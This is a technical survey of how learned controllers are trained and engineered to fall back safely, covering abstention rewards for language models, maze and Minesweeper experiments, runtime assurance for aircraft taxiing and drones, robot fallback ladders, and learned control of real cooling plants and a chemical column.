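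The logarithm also changes which policy is best. Suppose the model attempts a problem with probability t, and an attempt succeeds with probability q, where q < c. Expected reward is highest when the model never attempts the problem (t = 0). The logarithmic objective is highest at t = (1 − c)/(1 − q), where the model errs with probability 1 − c. With c = 0.8 and q = 0.1, the model would still attempt the problem in 22% of cases and get it wrong in 20% of all cases.

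Actual training probably pushes the model towards fallback more than this formula predicts, because it uses a limited number of attempts. When none of them succeeds, the first term drops out and the update only moves probability from errors to fallback. Still, a model trained this way may not fall back on every problem where the reward favours it.

### A maze with a safe square

The experiment closest to control uses a small image-processing network instead of a language model. The agent moves through a maze on a 15-by-15 grid. It succeeds if it reaches the goal within 50 steps, which is always possible, and fails if it hits a wall or runs out of time. Its fallback is to walk to a safe square, which always has a clear path from the start.

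With c = 0.4, GRPO and a similar algorithm called RLOO both collapsed. After a few updates, the agent always went to the safe square instead of trying for the goal. With RLOO, the useful range of c was narrow. At 0.1, the agent stopped using the safe square and made many errors. At 0.2, which was close to its initial success rate, it still had some success but soon stopped improving. At every tested value of 0.3 or more, it collapsed to the safe square, so a designer who raised c from 0.2 to 0.3 to make the agent slightly more careful would have stopped it from trying for the goal.

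Adding a bonus for randomness, the usual remedy for a policy that settles too early, did not help. With most settings, the policy still ended up falling back permanently, and with the strongest setting, the policy trained with RLOO ended up permanently making errors.

In tests with three random seeds, the agent reached the goal more often at a given error rate with the logarithmic objective than with any of the alternatives. But at c = 0.8, this method also collapsed when each update used 16 or 32 attempts, and it kept some success only with 64. The proof that the signal survives applies to the exact gradient, while training estimates the gradient from a few attempts. If the agent succeeds 2% of the time, 72% of updates with 16 attempts contain no successes, as do 27% of updates with 64.

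### Mathematics problems and Minesweeper

The language models' fallback was to answer "I don't know". Arora and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and varied c within a single model. They added a sentence after each problem that specified the level of caution, from always attempting an answer (c = 0) to being "quite careful" and not guessing (c = 0.8), and changed the reward for abstaining to match. A user can then choose the level of caution without retraining the model.

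On AIME problems, the larger model gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time at c = 0 and 8.9% at c = 0.8. Its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points, so nearly all the answers it withheld would have been wrong. It still answered too often to maximize its reward. Its success rate was at most 20.9% at c = 0 and therefore at most 17.8% at c = 0.8, so no more than two-thirds of the answers it gave at c = 0.8 were right. At that setting, answering increases the expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 80%.

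The alternatives were less reliable. RLOO with c = 0.4 made the smaller model abstain on every training problem. Tying the reward for abstaining to the model's current success rate had worked tolerably in the maze, but here the larger model abstained on about 30% of training attempts at first, then abruptly stopped abstaining around step 850. Another baseline trained the model to state its confidence and withheld answers when that confidence was below a threshold. It gave fewer right answers at the same error rate.

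The trained model often writes out its reasons for abstaining. In a problem about marbles in an urn, it derived that the product of two whole numbers was 5/3, wrote that this was impossible, and abstained. Its intermediate steps produced the evidence that its attempt had failed. A network that maps sensor readings directly to a valve position has no such steps.

Minesweeper adds actions that the model can't undo. The board has 36 cells and six hidden mines, and revealing a mine ends the game and counts as an error. Clearing every safe cell counts as a success, and surviving to the last turn without clearing them all counts as a fallback. The researchers trained the model on puzzles with a limit of 8 turns and tested it on 500 new ones with a limit of 12.

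| Training | Success | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for fallback | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| Logarithmic, c = 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| Logarithmic, c = 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
| Logarithmic, c = 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% |
| RLOO, c = 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

Without a reward for fallback, errors became much more frequent in the second half of the game. As the turns ran out, a safe move brought no reward unless the model could still finish, so gambling had a higher expected reward. With c = 0.5, errors stayed rare to the end. Success also rose by 10 points, perhaps because careful play leads to boards that are easier to finish. That gap is too large to come from the choice of 500 puzzles, but each setting seems to have had only one training run, so some of the gap may be due to luck.

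### Questions unlike those in training

Controllers can meet unfamiliar conditions, so it matters whether a model that learned to fall back on one kind of task also does so on others. Arora and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter mathematics model on AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets on subjects such as medicine, history and moral dilemmas. Of the 8,220 questions they used, 45% had no proper answer, for example because a necessary fact was missing or the question rested on a false premise.

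The score was F1, which combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. It rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8. A standard Qwen3 model of the same size, without this training, scored 0.590. The caution setting therefore still worked on subjects far from mathematics.

The improvement is smaller than it looks. A model that abstained on every question would score about 0.62 if all the questions counted together, so the standard version did worse than always abstaining, and the trained version did only a little better than that. But the training taught the model to abstain on questions that are too hard for it, and the benchmark penalises this when the question has an answer. The researchers see only hints of generalisation.

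An unforeseen grid outage may also be harder for a model to notice than a missing fact in a question, because the grid readings may all look ordinary, while the question's own text contains evidence of the problem. Arora and colleagues report no test of the maze agent in a changed maze, which would be the nearest equivalent to such an outage. The longer Minesweeper games are a mild shift, since the board and the rules stayed the same.

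### How often leading models guess

The most capable language models still differ widely in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics for the testing company Artificial Analysis, which revised the questions in October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the current definition of the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 18 wrong and declines 12, its rate is 18/30, or 60%.

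The figures in the table come from that page and from two Artificial Analysis publications, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Developer | Effort | Guessed when it could not answer correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% |
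| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% |

A model can have a high rate and still make few errors overall. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model in the test, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore gets about 12% wrong, out of the 21% it doesn't answer correctly, so its rate is about 57%. A model also doesn't need much knowledge to have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%.

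The rate can change quickly from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Those figures come from the earlier set of questions, so the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra does not show that guessing has increased again. Rates vary between developers, which suggests that guessing depends largely on how they train their models, though the test cannot show which part of training is responsible.

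### From answers to commands

The incentive to guess and the danger of collapse also apply to physical control. The maze agent is an ordinary small policy network, and it collapsed just as the language models did. The method needs only a simulator that records how each attempt ended, without labels for the situations in which the controller should fall back.

Control is likely to need higher values of c than these experiments used. In the earlier example of Chow's rule, a penalty of 9 for an error raised the threshold for acting from 0.5 to 0.95, which corresponds to c = 0.95 here. Arora and colleagues tested values only up to 0.8, where the maze agent already needed 64 attempts per update to avoid collapse. Training a very cautious controller may therefore take many more simulated attempts, and engineers would have to check that it still does useful work.

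A fallback that is safe in these tasks may not be safe for a controller. Answering "I don't know" leaves a mathematics problem unchanged, the passage to the safe square never closes, and a Minesweeper player can safely use up its turns by choosing cells that are already open. But on the three-line grid after the storm, doing nothing ends in a blackout.

If the designer gives the agent c whenever it declines to act, the agent can get c while the lines overload. The reward has to depend on the resulting state, as in the maze, where the agent gets c for reaching the safe square. On the grid, success could mean supplying all 240 MW within the limits, and fallback could mean staying within them after shedding some load. After the storm, success is impossible, but shedding 40 MW earns c and doing nothing earns 0.

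Even then, the controller learns to fall back only in the kinds of states where it failed during training. Such a reward might have taught the CoinRun agent to stop before a difficult jump, but running right never made it miss the coin in training, so it would not have learned to stop when the coin was elsewhere. A controller can also remain nearly certain to keep acting just past the point where it should fall back.

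A controller also has less time than a language model answering a question. The language model can reason for pages before it gives up, and the problem doesn't get harder in the meantime. But if a grid agent uses the last few steps before an overloaded line trips to try an action that is unlikely to work, shedding 40 MW afterward may no longer prevent a blackout.

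## An aircraft taxiing system that keeps a safe stop within reach

A fallback helps only if it starts while it can still succeed. Since the 1990s, control engineers have tried to ensure this by letting an advanced controller run only in states from which a simpler one could still recover. A 2023 design from Stanford University applies the idea to an aircraft that steers along a runway using a camera and a neural network.

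### A simple controller in reserve

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi called this arrangement the Simplex architecture in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995). They wanted to let factories upgrade control software without halting production. Identical copies of a program share its design errors, so Simplex pairs a complex controller that may have errors with a simple one that engineers have verified. To demonstrate this, they balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it, and invited the audience to insert bugs into the software while it ran. They report that such changes could improve the balancing but not degrade it.

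Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains that this works even when nobody can judge whether a particular command is correct. The system only has to predict the state that the command leads to, and reject the command if the simple controller might be unable to recover from that state. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. While the main controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

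Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, define the region using two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no limit at the moment. The safe set is the part of it from which the backup controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule in a compact form:

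command sent = proposed command, if the predicted next state is in the safe set; otherwise, the backup command

Suppose a vehicle is heading for a wall at speed v, and its backup controller brakes at a constant rate b. The vehicle needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so the safe set contains the states in which the wall is at least that far away. At 20 m/s, with braking at 5 m/s², the distance is 40 m. If the vehicle is 48 m from the wall and holds its speed for another half-second step, it will be 38 m away, and even full braking from there ends in a collision at about 4.5 m/s. Under the rule, the vehicle therefore starts braking at 48 m and stops with 8 m to spare. A check that tests only whether the next state is within limits, like the runtime shield for grid agents, would have let the vehicle continue.

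A backup can make a system safe without bringing it to rest. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 whose student pilot lost consciousness in a turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up.

The size of the safe set depends on the backup controller. A weak backup can recover from only a few states, so it has to take over often. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) criticises earlier design methods for guaranteeing only eventual recovery over a small region. It proposes a method that maximises that region and adds a deadline for recovery.

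### When the camera becomes unreliable

Simplex requires the current state, but in many robots the state estimate comes from the neural network that may fail. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) studied this problem in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, using a simulated aircraft taxiing at about 5 m/s. A network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. They trained it on 40,000 images from clear mornings. When they added rain 20 seconds into each of 20 runs, the estimates degraded immediately. The controller kept steering by them, and the aircraft left the runway every time.

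A fallback for this aircraft has to work without the camera. Sinha and colleagues assume that some simpler measurement stays accurate, in this case the speed. They then define a recovery set, a set of safe states that the aircraft never leaves as long as it follows a recovery policy based only on that measurement. In symbols, R is a recovery set if

f(x, π(y), w) is in R for every state x in R and every disturbance w within known bounds

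Here f gives the next state, y is the simple measurement and π is the recovery policy. For the aircraft, R contains every state in which it is stopped within 6 m of the centre line. The policy is to remain stopped, which keeps the aircraft on the runway without requiring an estimate of its position.

To keep this set within reach, they use model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again. At each step, the controller computes a normal plan and a recovery plan that reaches the recovery set without the camera. Both plans must start with the same command. If an alarm sounds after that command, the aircraft continues with the second command of the stored recovery plan, because it can't safely compute a new plan from an unreliable position estimate.

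The recovery plan must work for every position and heading the aircraft might have. Sinha and colleagues count an estimate as reliable if it is within 1.3 m of the true position and 7° of the true heading. Suppose the aircraft appears to point straight along the runway, continues at 5 m/s for one second and then takes three seconds to stop. It covers 12.5 m, and if its heading is 7° off, it drifts 1.5 m sideways. With the position error of 1.3 m, it could end up 2.8 m further from the centre line than it now appears to be. The planner must therefore keep the estimated position within 3.2 m of the centre line. Tolerating larger errors would narrow this band, while tolerating only smaller ones would trigger the fallback more often.

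*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies similar reasoning to cars whose view is partly blocked. The car follows an optimistic plan only if it will still have a safe fallback at the next step, whatever other road users do. Otherwise it follows the fallback from the previous step. In practice, the planner assumes others obey the traffic rules, so the guarantee doesn't cover a driver who runs a red light.

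### Calibrating the alarm

The taxiing system's monitor uses a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses each image and then reconstructs it. Because the autoencoder was trained on the same clear-morning images, it should reconstruct unfamiliar ones poorly, so the size of its error serves as a warning score.

To set the threshold, Sinha and colleagues recorded 100 runs in varied weather, with the true position known throughout. If the position or heading estimate went outside its tolerance during a run, they kept only the score from the first moment this happened, much as Feldman and colleagues did. Later moments don't matter because an alarm at the first one would already have taken the camera out of use.

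The limit on missed faults is the one Luo and colleagues proved, δ + 1/(M + 1), where M is now the number of runs with a fault. For example, with 39 such runs and δ = 7.5%, the limit is 10%, and the alarm sounds for any score above the third lowest. Only about a third of the simulated runs had bad weather, so the actual threshold depended on at most about 33 faults.

The resulting guarantee covers the whole run:

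chance of staying within the limits ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(M + 1) − TV

TV is the total variation distance between the faults in calibration and those in deployment. The guarantee also assumes that disturbances stay within their bounds, the speed measurement remains accurate, and a recovery plan exists at the start.

TV is zero only if the calibration runs represent the conditions the aircraft will meet. The calibration and test runs used the same seven types of weather, including darkness, blur, rain and snow. The system can therefore handle conditions missing from the network's training, but it has no useful guarantee for conditions also missing from the calibration. For example, if smoke misled the position network but the autoencoder reconstructed the smoky image well, the aircraft would keep steering.

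### Stopping on the runway and landing beside a road

In 900 test runs, the miss rate stayed below its limit at every setting. Even with a limit of 5%, the monitor raised almost no alarms in runs without a fault. With a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. That is better than the promised 90%, partly because most runs had no bad weather. If a third of runs have a fault and the monitor misses a tenth of those faults, only about 3% of all runs are at risk.

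Sinha and colleagues also took the runs where the fallback took over and simulated them without it. The aircraft would have failed in over 80% of them. In the others, the fallback stopped the aircraft because of an estimation error that would have done no harm. The method cannot resume normal operation after a stop.

The experiments with a four-rotor drone test only the planner, because the researchers gave it a perfect monitor. When the drone's simulated vision failed, its position readings became random. In a landing test, its recovery policy was to fly upwards, which requires knowing only its orientation and velocity. The drone abandoned the landing and flew away safely, but it crashed when it used a planner that assumed reliable vision.

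In another test, the drone had to cross a strip of ground 2 m wide, representing a busy road, on which it must not land. It slowed down and kept a landing place on the near side within reach until it found a plan to reach the far side. A drone using a rival planner could also fall back on landing, but it didn't adjust its normal flight to keep a landing place within reach. It looked for one only after losing its vision, and it came down on the road.

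### Preparing for unfamiliar hazards

Engineers chose these recovery sets in advance. A drone instructed to land on a flat roof also needs to recognise if a roof is on fire. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system built for such cases. During normal operation, a model that handles images and text marks possible landing places in the camera view, and a language model lists general dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature".

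FORTRESS then uses an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. If the description of a place is closer to a listed danger than descriptions of known safe scenes usually are, the planner avoids that place. Ganai and colleagues tested this on invented descriptions for boats and road vehicles, and on data from a walking robot in a room under construction. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of dangerous scenes detected and the share of safe scenes accepted.

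| Method | Boats | Road vehicles | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Asking o3-mini about each scene | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The best version of FORTRESS beats direct questioning in every column, but the embedding model behind that best version differs each time. An engineer who had chosen Voyage AI after the boat test would have done worse on the walking robot than one who asked o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, directly. Even the best version for that robot missed 18% of the dangerous scenes.

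The clearer advantage is speed, because FORTRESS finds landing places and lists dangers before any emergency. On the drone, these steps took 5.8 seconds and 4 to 16 seconds respectively, with the second depending on the model. After an alarm, the safety check took 0.011 seconds and planning a route took 1.28 seconds on average. A drone flying at 5 m/s would still travel 6.4 m before it had a route.

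Unlike the taxiing system, FORTRESS doesn't guarantee that a safe route will exist when the alarm sounds. If it can't find one, it tries other landing places, which takes time. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a robot needs a safe way to wait when the delay exceeds the remaining safety margin. A drone can perhaps hover, but a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall.

### A ladder of fallbacks

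The system in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) proposes up to 16 actions, ranks them with a learned prediction of progress and risk, and removes those that fail a set of fixed safety checks. One of these checks is the Simplex condition that the robot must still be able to brake safely after the action. If no action remains, the robot follows a fixed order of fallbacks: it makes a safe stop, backs up to an earlier state, searches for a new plan, and finally asks a person to take over.

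They ran each version of the system through 600 simulated episodes of household-style tasks:

| Version | Success | Collision | Stuck | Used a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| One-step collision check | 53% | 11% | 14% | 6% |
| All safety checks | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| All safety checks and learned ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

Replacing the one-step check with the full set cut collisions from 11% to 4%. The braking condition probably accounts for part of the drop, but the full set also adds checks on balance and joint limits. The robot got stuck more often with the full set until the learned ranking helped it choose better among the permitted actions. The fall in fallback use from 11% to 8% is less certain, since a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the episodes were independent. Collisions still occurred in 3% of episodes,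 about 18, despite all the checks.

Zhong and colleagues argue that designers should report how often a robot resorts to each fallback, because a robot that is safe only because it constantly stops is useless. However, they report only that people intervened in 12% of episodes with the complete system, not how many of these interventions came after the other fallbacks had failed.

Some ladders have no safe stop. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026) describes one for humanoid robots doing acrobatics. The robot can complete the manoeuvre, give it up but stay upright, or fall in a way that limits the damage. At each step, it uses the policy that sacrifices the least among those still predicted to work, and it can't move back up the ladder during the same manoeuvre. The designers set the threshold for giving up the manoeuvre to allow at most 1% false alarms.

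Two driving systems use an unverified stop as their last resort. In *Mosaic* (2026), the car brakes at 8 m/s² if neither the learned planner nor the rule-based one produces a plan that passes verification. *AutoAgent0* (2026) also brakes when no plan passes, and acknowledges that this braking lacks the assurance of a verified plan. In Simplex, by contrast, the backup is the part that engineers have verified most thoroughly. An unverified stop may still be the best choice available, but a car that stops in the wrong place can also cause harm.

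### Where the trust goes

Engineers who use the taxiing design have to trust the monitor, the model of how the aircraft moves, and the recovery set instead of the position network, which the design doesn't make more reliable. This is usually better, because a braking model has only a few numbers, which engineers can measure on a runway, while the first layer of the position network alone has more than eight million weights.

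But the event that disables the network can also make the model wrong. For example, rain that obscures the camera may also make the runway slippery. Halving the braking rate in the earlier calculation doubles the braking distance from 7.5 to 15 m and raises the sideways drift from 1.5 to 2.4 m. An aircraft that appeared to be 3.2 m from the centre line could then stop 6.9 m from it, outside the limit. Sinha and colleagues grade their weather by how much it reduces visibility and don't mention any change in grip. Engineers could always plan for a slippery runway, but the permitted band would shrink from 3.2 to 2.3 m.

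The recovery set can also leave out a danger. Stopping within 6 m of the centre line keeps the aircraft on the runway but doesn't protect it from another aircraft coming in to land. The study's definition of safety covers only the runway edges.

### What a power grid needs in place of a stop

A grid has no equivalent of a parked aircraft, because switching everything off is the blackout the controller is supposed to prevent. Sha and colleagues designed their safety controller for systems like this, which can do damage if they fail. A grid version would need a set of operating states that a simple controller can maintain using reliable measurements. *Determining Disturbance Recovery Conditions* (2025) offers a related concept, a recovery region for each possible disturbance, containing the conditions from which the system returns to its desired operating point. The safety margin is the shortest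 distance to the region's edge.

Suppose the three parallel lines from the earlier example have an automatic scheme that can disconnect 40 MW of customers before an overloaded line trips. If one line fails while the three carry 240 MW, shedding 40 MW brings the other two exactly to their limits of 100 MW each. The grid is therefore at the edge of its recovery region when it carries 240 MW, and has a margin of 20 MW when it carries 220 MW.

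This test can reject commands that a one-step shield would approve. Suppose demand is 190 MW and a learned controller proposes to open one of three lines. The remaining two will carry 95 MW each, which is within their limits. But if a storm then removes another line, the last one will carry all 190 MW, and shedding 40 MW will still leave it at one and a half times its limit. The controller should therefore keep all three lines in service.

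After a storm, the recovery region is smaller. With two lines left, shedding 40 MW ends the overload, but the grid still carries 200 MW and can't survive another outage. To be recoverable again, it would have to carry no more than 140 MW, so the operator must either disconnect another 60 MW of customers or accept the risk until the third line returns. Meanwhile, if demand from the remaining customers rises by 5%, the simple controller must shed another 10 MW to stay within the limits.

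## Learned control of real cooling plants

The rules that ran a cooling plant before anyone added a neural network are a simple controller that can keep the plant in an acceptable state. Engineers have to design such a controller for a power grid. Learned controllers have run real cooling equipment for months at a time, so this evidence comes from working plants instead of simulators. Nearly all of it comes from the companies and researchers who built the controllers, which is its main weakness.

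### Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, which data-centre operators entered by hand. The operators found this too much work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which sends settings directly to the plant.

Every five minutes, the system's cloud software reads thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict the energy use and temperatures that would follow from different combinations of settings. The software discards low-confidence actions and those that break the operators' safety limits. It then picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use. The data centre's local control system checks the command against its own limits before carrying it out.

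The second check can stop a command that breaks a local limit, but a harmful command within both sets of limits will pass. If the system violates a safety limit, the plant automatically and smoothly switches to a neutral state. Operators can also switch from AI control to the conventional rules at any time.

Energy savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao measured them against the plants' past performance, not against a conventional controller running in the same period, so other changes may have contributed. They don't report how often the automatic switch happened.

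Operators could not always tell a good command from a bad one by looking at it. During a tornado watch in 2018, the system chose settings that staff at a data centre in the American Midwest found counterintuitive, according to Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018). A closer look showed that the settings saved energy in those conditions.

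The system's current status is unclear. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes it as making recommendations that operators review and carry out, as they did in 2016. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning because there is no public primary source. The best public evidence about its algorithm comes from a later commercial-building project whose developers describe their method as similar.

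### Three months in each of two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a controller called BCOOLER on a university's cooling plant and on a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The researchers worked with Trane, a maker of building control systems. Every five minutes, BCOOLER chose up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps.

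Each trial lasted three months, with BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller running the cooling plant on alternate days. The researchers compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, and left out the first two hours after each change of controller. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less in the mixed-use building. It saved less in hot weather and under heavy load, perhaps because equipment near full capacity can be run in fewer ways.

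BCOOLER has no policy network. Instead, an ensemble of ten networks predicts energy use and 24 other quantities with limits, over the next 15 minutes. The software generates about 100,000 candidate actions that satisfy 59 fixed rules for commands. It then uses the average μ of the ten predictions and their standard deviation σ:

keep an action only if μ + σ for each limited quantity is within its limit

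choose the remaining action with the lowest μ + σ for energy

(For a lower limit, the margin works in the other direction.) In this invented example, the supply water must not exceed 45°F, about 7°C:

| Action | Water temperature, μ and σ | Power, μ and σ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 and 0.5°F | 500 and 10 kW | Allowed, scores 510 |
| B | 43 and 1°F | 480 and 60 kW | Allowed, scores 540 |
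| C | 44 and 2°F | 450 and 20 kW | Rejected, 46°F is over the limit |

BCOOLER chooses A. B has the lower predicted power, but the networks' predictions for it differ, and BCOOLER penalizes that disagreement. The penalty makes the search less likely to pick an action whose benefit is overestimated.

In 5% of steps, or about 14 times a day, BCOOLER favours uncertain actions instead, to collect data about them. It subtracts σ from the predicted power, so B scores 420 and A scores 490, and then picks at random, with lower scores more likely. C remains barred because the limits still apply. Exploring only within the limits is sensible, since a wrong guess about energy mainly costs money.

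Unlike a softmax, this search can end without choosing an action. Trane's controller took over when no candidate passed, when BCOOLER violated a limit by more than a tolerated amount, or when either company switched BCOOLER off. After a manual shutdown, Trane had to switch BCOOLER back on by hand. The Simplex architecture intervenes while recovery is still certain, whereas BCOOLER's automatic handover could happen after a limit had been breached. The researchers accepted this because the buildings could tolerate small violations.

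### Networks that ignored their own commands

Early versions of BCOOLER's networks often ignored the proposed action when predicting its effects. Trane's controller followed fixed rules, so many settings had barely changed in the historical records, and a network could predict energy use well from the weather and the load alone. Ten networks with this fault could easily make similar predictions, so measuring their disagreement would give no warning.

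The average prediction error did not reveal the fault either. Luo and colleagues found it by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. For example, the records showed that running two chillers instead of one used more power at a load of 200 tons (about 700 kW of cooling) but less at 800 tons. Early networks' predictions did not change with the number of chillers. The team improved the networks by using only 50 of the 176 available measurements and by training only on data from BCOOLER's operation, although Trane's controller had produced about ten times as much.

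Some sensors stuck at one value, while others jumped or drifted. The software detected many of these faults and filled short gaps with earlier readings, but the team noticed some faults only by watching BCOOLER closely or after the plant had taken back control from it.

BCOOLER also learned to compensate for a badly calibrated sensor. A chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the one on the shared supply pipe, where the water could be no warmer than 45°F. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F and got water at 45°F. This saved energy but worked only while the error stayed the same. If a technician corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would produce water at 47°F, above the limit. BCOOLER retrained daily, but it would need data from after the correction to learn the new relationship between setting and water temperature.

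Some handovers happened because the limits supplied by facility managers contradicted each other and left no permitted action, not because of danger or unfamiliar conditions. The managers had never had to write down every limit as an inequality before. The team also found that BCOOLER's rules barred useful actions that Trane's controller took. A high rate of handovers could therefore mean that the limits were badly written, even if the networks were working well.

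### Why handing back is cheap

If BCOOLER saves 13% while it is in control and Trane's rules take over for a tenth of the time, the saving falls to 11.7%. The threshold for switching to Trane's rules can be cautious because the building stays cool either way and a false alarm only reduces the saving.

There is also usually time to hand back control, because a building's air, walls and furniture warm gradually when the chilled water is slightly too warm, and BCOOLER could not set a chiller above 52°F. But switching a chiller on or off has longer consequences, since chillers were not to switch on and off more than once every two hours. BCOOLER's networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the researchers used hand-written rules to decide how many chillers to run.

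A complete loss of cooling is much more urgent, especially in a data centre. In a room with 2,000 cubic metres of air and servers giving off 550 kW, the air would warm by 1°C every four or five seconds if it absorbed all the heat. Equipment and walls slow this considerably, but operators would still have only minutes to respond. Slow temperature changes therefore protect much less against a command that stops the fans than against a setpoint that is a few degrees wrong.

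The same arrangement would not suit a vehicle. At 5 m/s, the taxiing aircraft in the earlier example would travel 1.5 km between commands on a five-minute cycle. It could leave the runway within seconds of a wrong steering command, and a handover after that would be too late.

In some chemical reactors, a late handover can fail even if the backup does everything right. Suppose a reaction releases 1 MW of heat at 80°C, the heat release doubles with every 10°C rise, and the cooling system can remove at most 1.5 MW. At 84°C the reaction releases 1.3 MW, so full cooling lowers the temperature. At 88°C it releases 1.7 MW, and the temperature keeps rising despite full cooling. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) notes that chemical processes often have strict safety limits and too little plant data for training, and demonstrates its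 method on a simulated polymerisation reactor.

### Server rooms under direct control

BCOOLER sent its settings through a building management system that could check and change them. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhan, Zhu and colleagues instead sent fan speeds and valve openings directly to the cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. They trained the policy on past records, without a simulator. Over more than 2,000 hours of operation in 2024, they observed no breach of the 25°C limit for the air supplied to the servers. The ratio of the cooling units' energy use to the servers' fell by 14–21%. This figure excludes the chillers that supply the cold water.

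The data centre's operator let the policy control 4 of the 11 units in a room, then 6, then all of them. In the early tests, the remaining units kept their conventional controllers, which could have compensated for some wrong commands. The main runs with every unit under learned control lasted one day in one room and just over two days in the other. Most of the 2,000 hours are therefore weaker evidence about what the policy would do alone.

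Each command was the average of the policy's last five outputs, which it produced every five minutes. If the policy suddenly began giving a wrong output, the command would move a fifth of the way toward it at first and reach it after 20 minutes, but a correction would take just as long. The researchers describe no automatic handover and no check on the policy's uncertainty.

Zhan and colleagues also compared several controllers in a test room with 22 servers, where they could take risks that the data centre would not allow. Two learned controllers saved energy but let the air exceed a stricter limit of 22°C. One of them used conservative Q-learning, which penalises unfamiliar actions. This is direct evidence that learned controllers can fail by acting wrongly on real equipment, although the researchers do not report whether either controller's own signals indicated doubt. *Artificial Intelligence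 for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) cites another study in which imitating existing control and then correcting unsafe actions reduced thermal violations far more than adjusting the reward.

Meta has used a learned policy to set the airflow in one pilot region since 2021. Its *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that the policy reduced fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average, while temperatures stayed within specification. Meta trained the policy in a physics-based simulator that included conditions absent from the company's records, to make the policy more reliable in unusual events. Meta does not describe a fallback or any occasion when the policy had to give up control.

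### Four years on a distillation column

The longest-running example is at a Japanese chemical plant owned by ENEOS Materials. Its operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid in a distillation column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible. A reinforcement learning algorithm from the automation company Yokogawa now adjusts the valves. It is a learned controller in a broader sense, because it uses kernel functions, which measure how similar states are, instead of the neural networks used elsewhere in this field.

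Engineers trained the controller in a simulator. For the next six months, it only made recommendations, which operators reviewed and entered themselves. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid-cooled supercomputers, proposes a more cautious step called shadow mode, in which the controller receives live data but nobody carries out its commands. Shadow mode shows which commands a controller would send, but not how the plant would respond to them.

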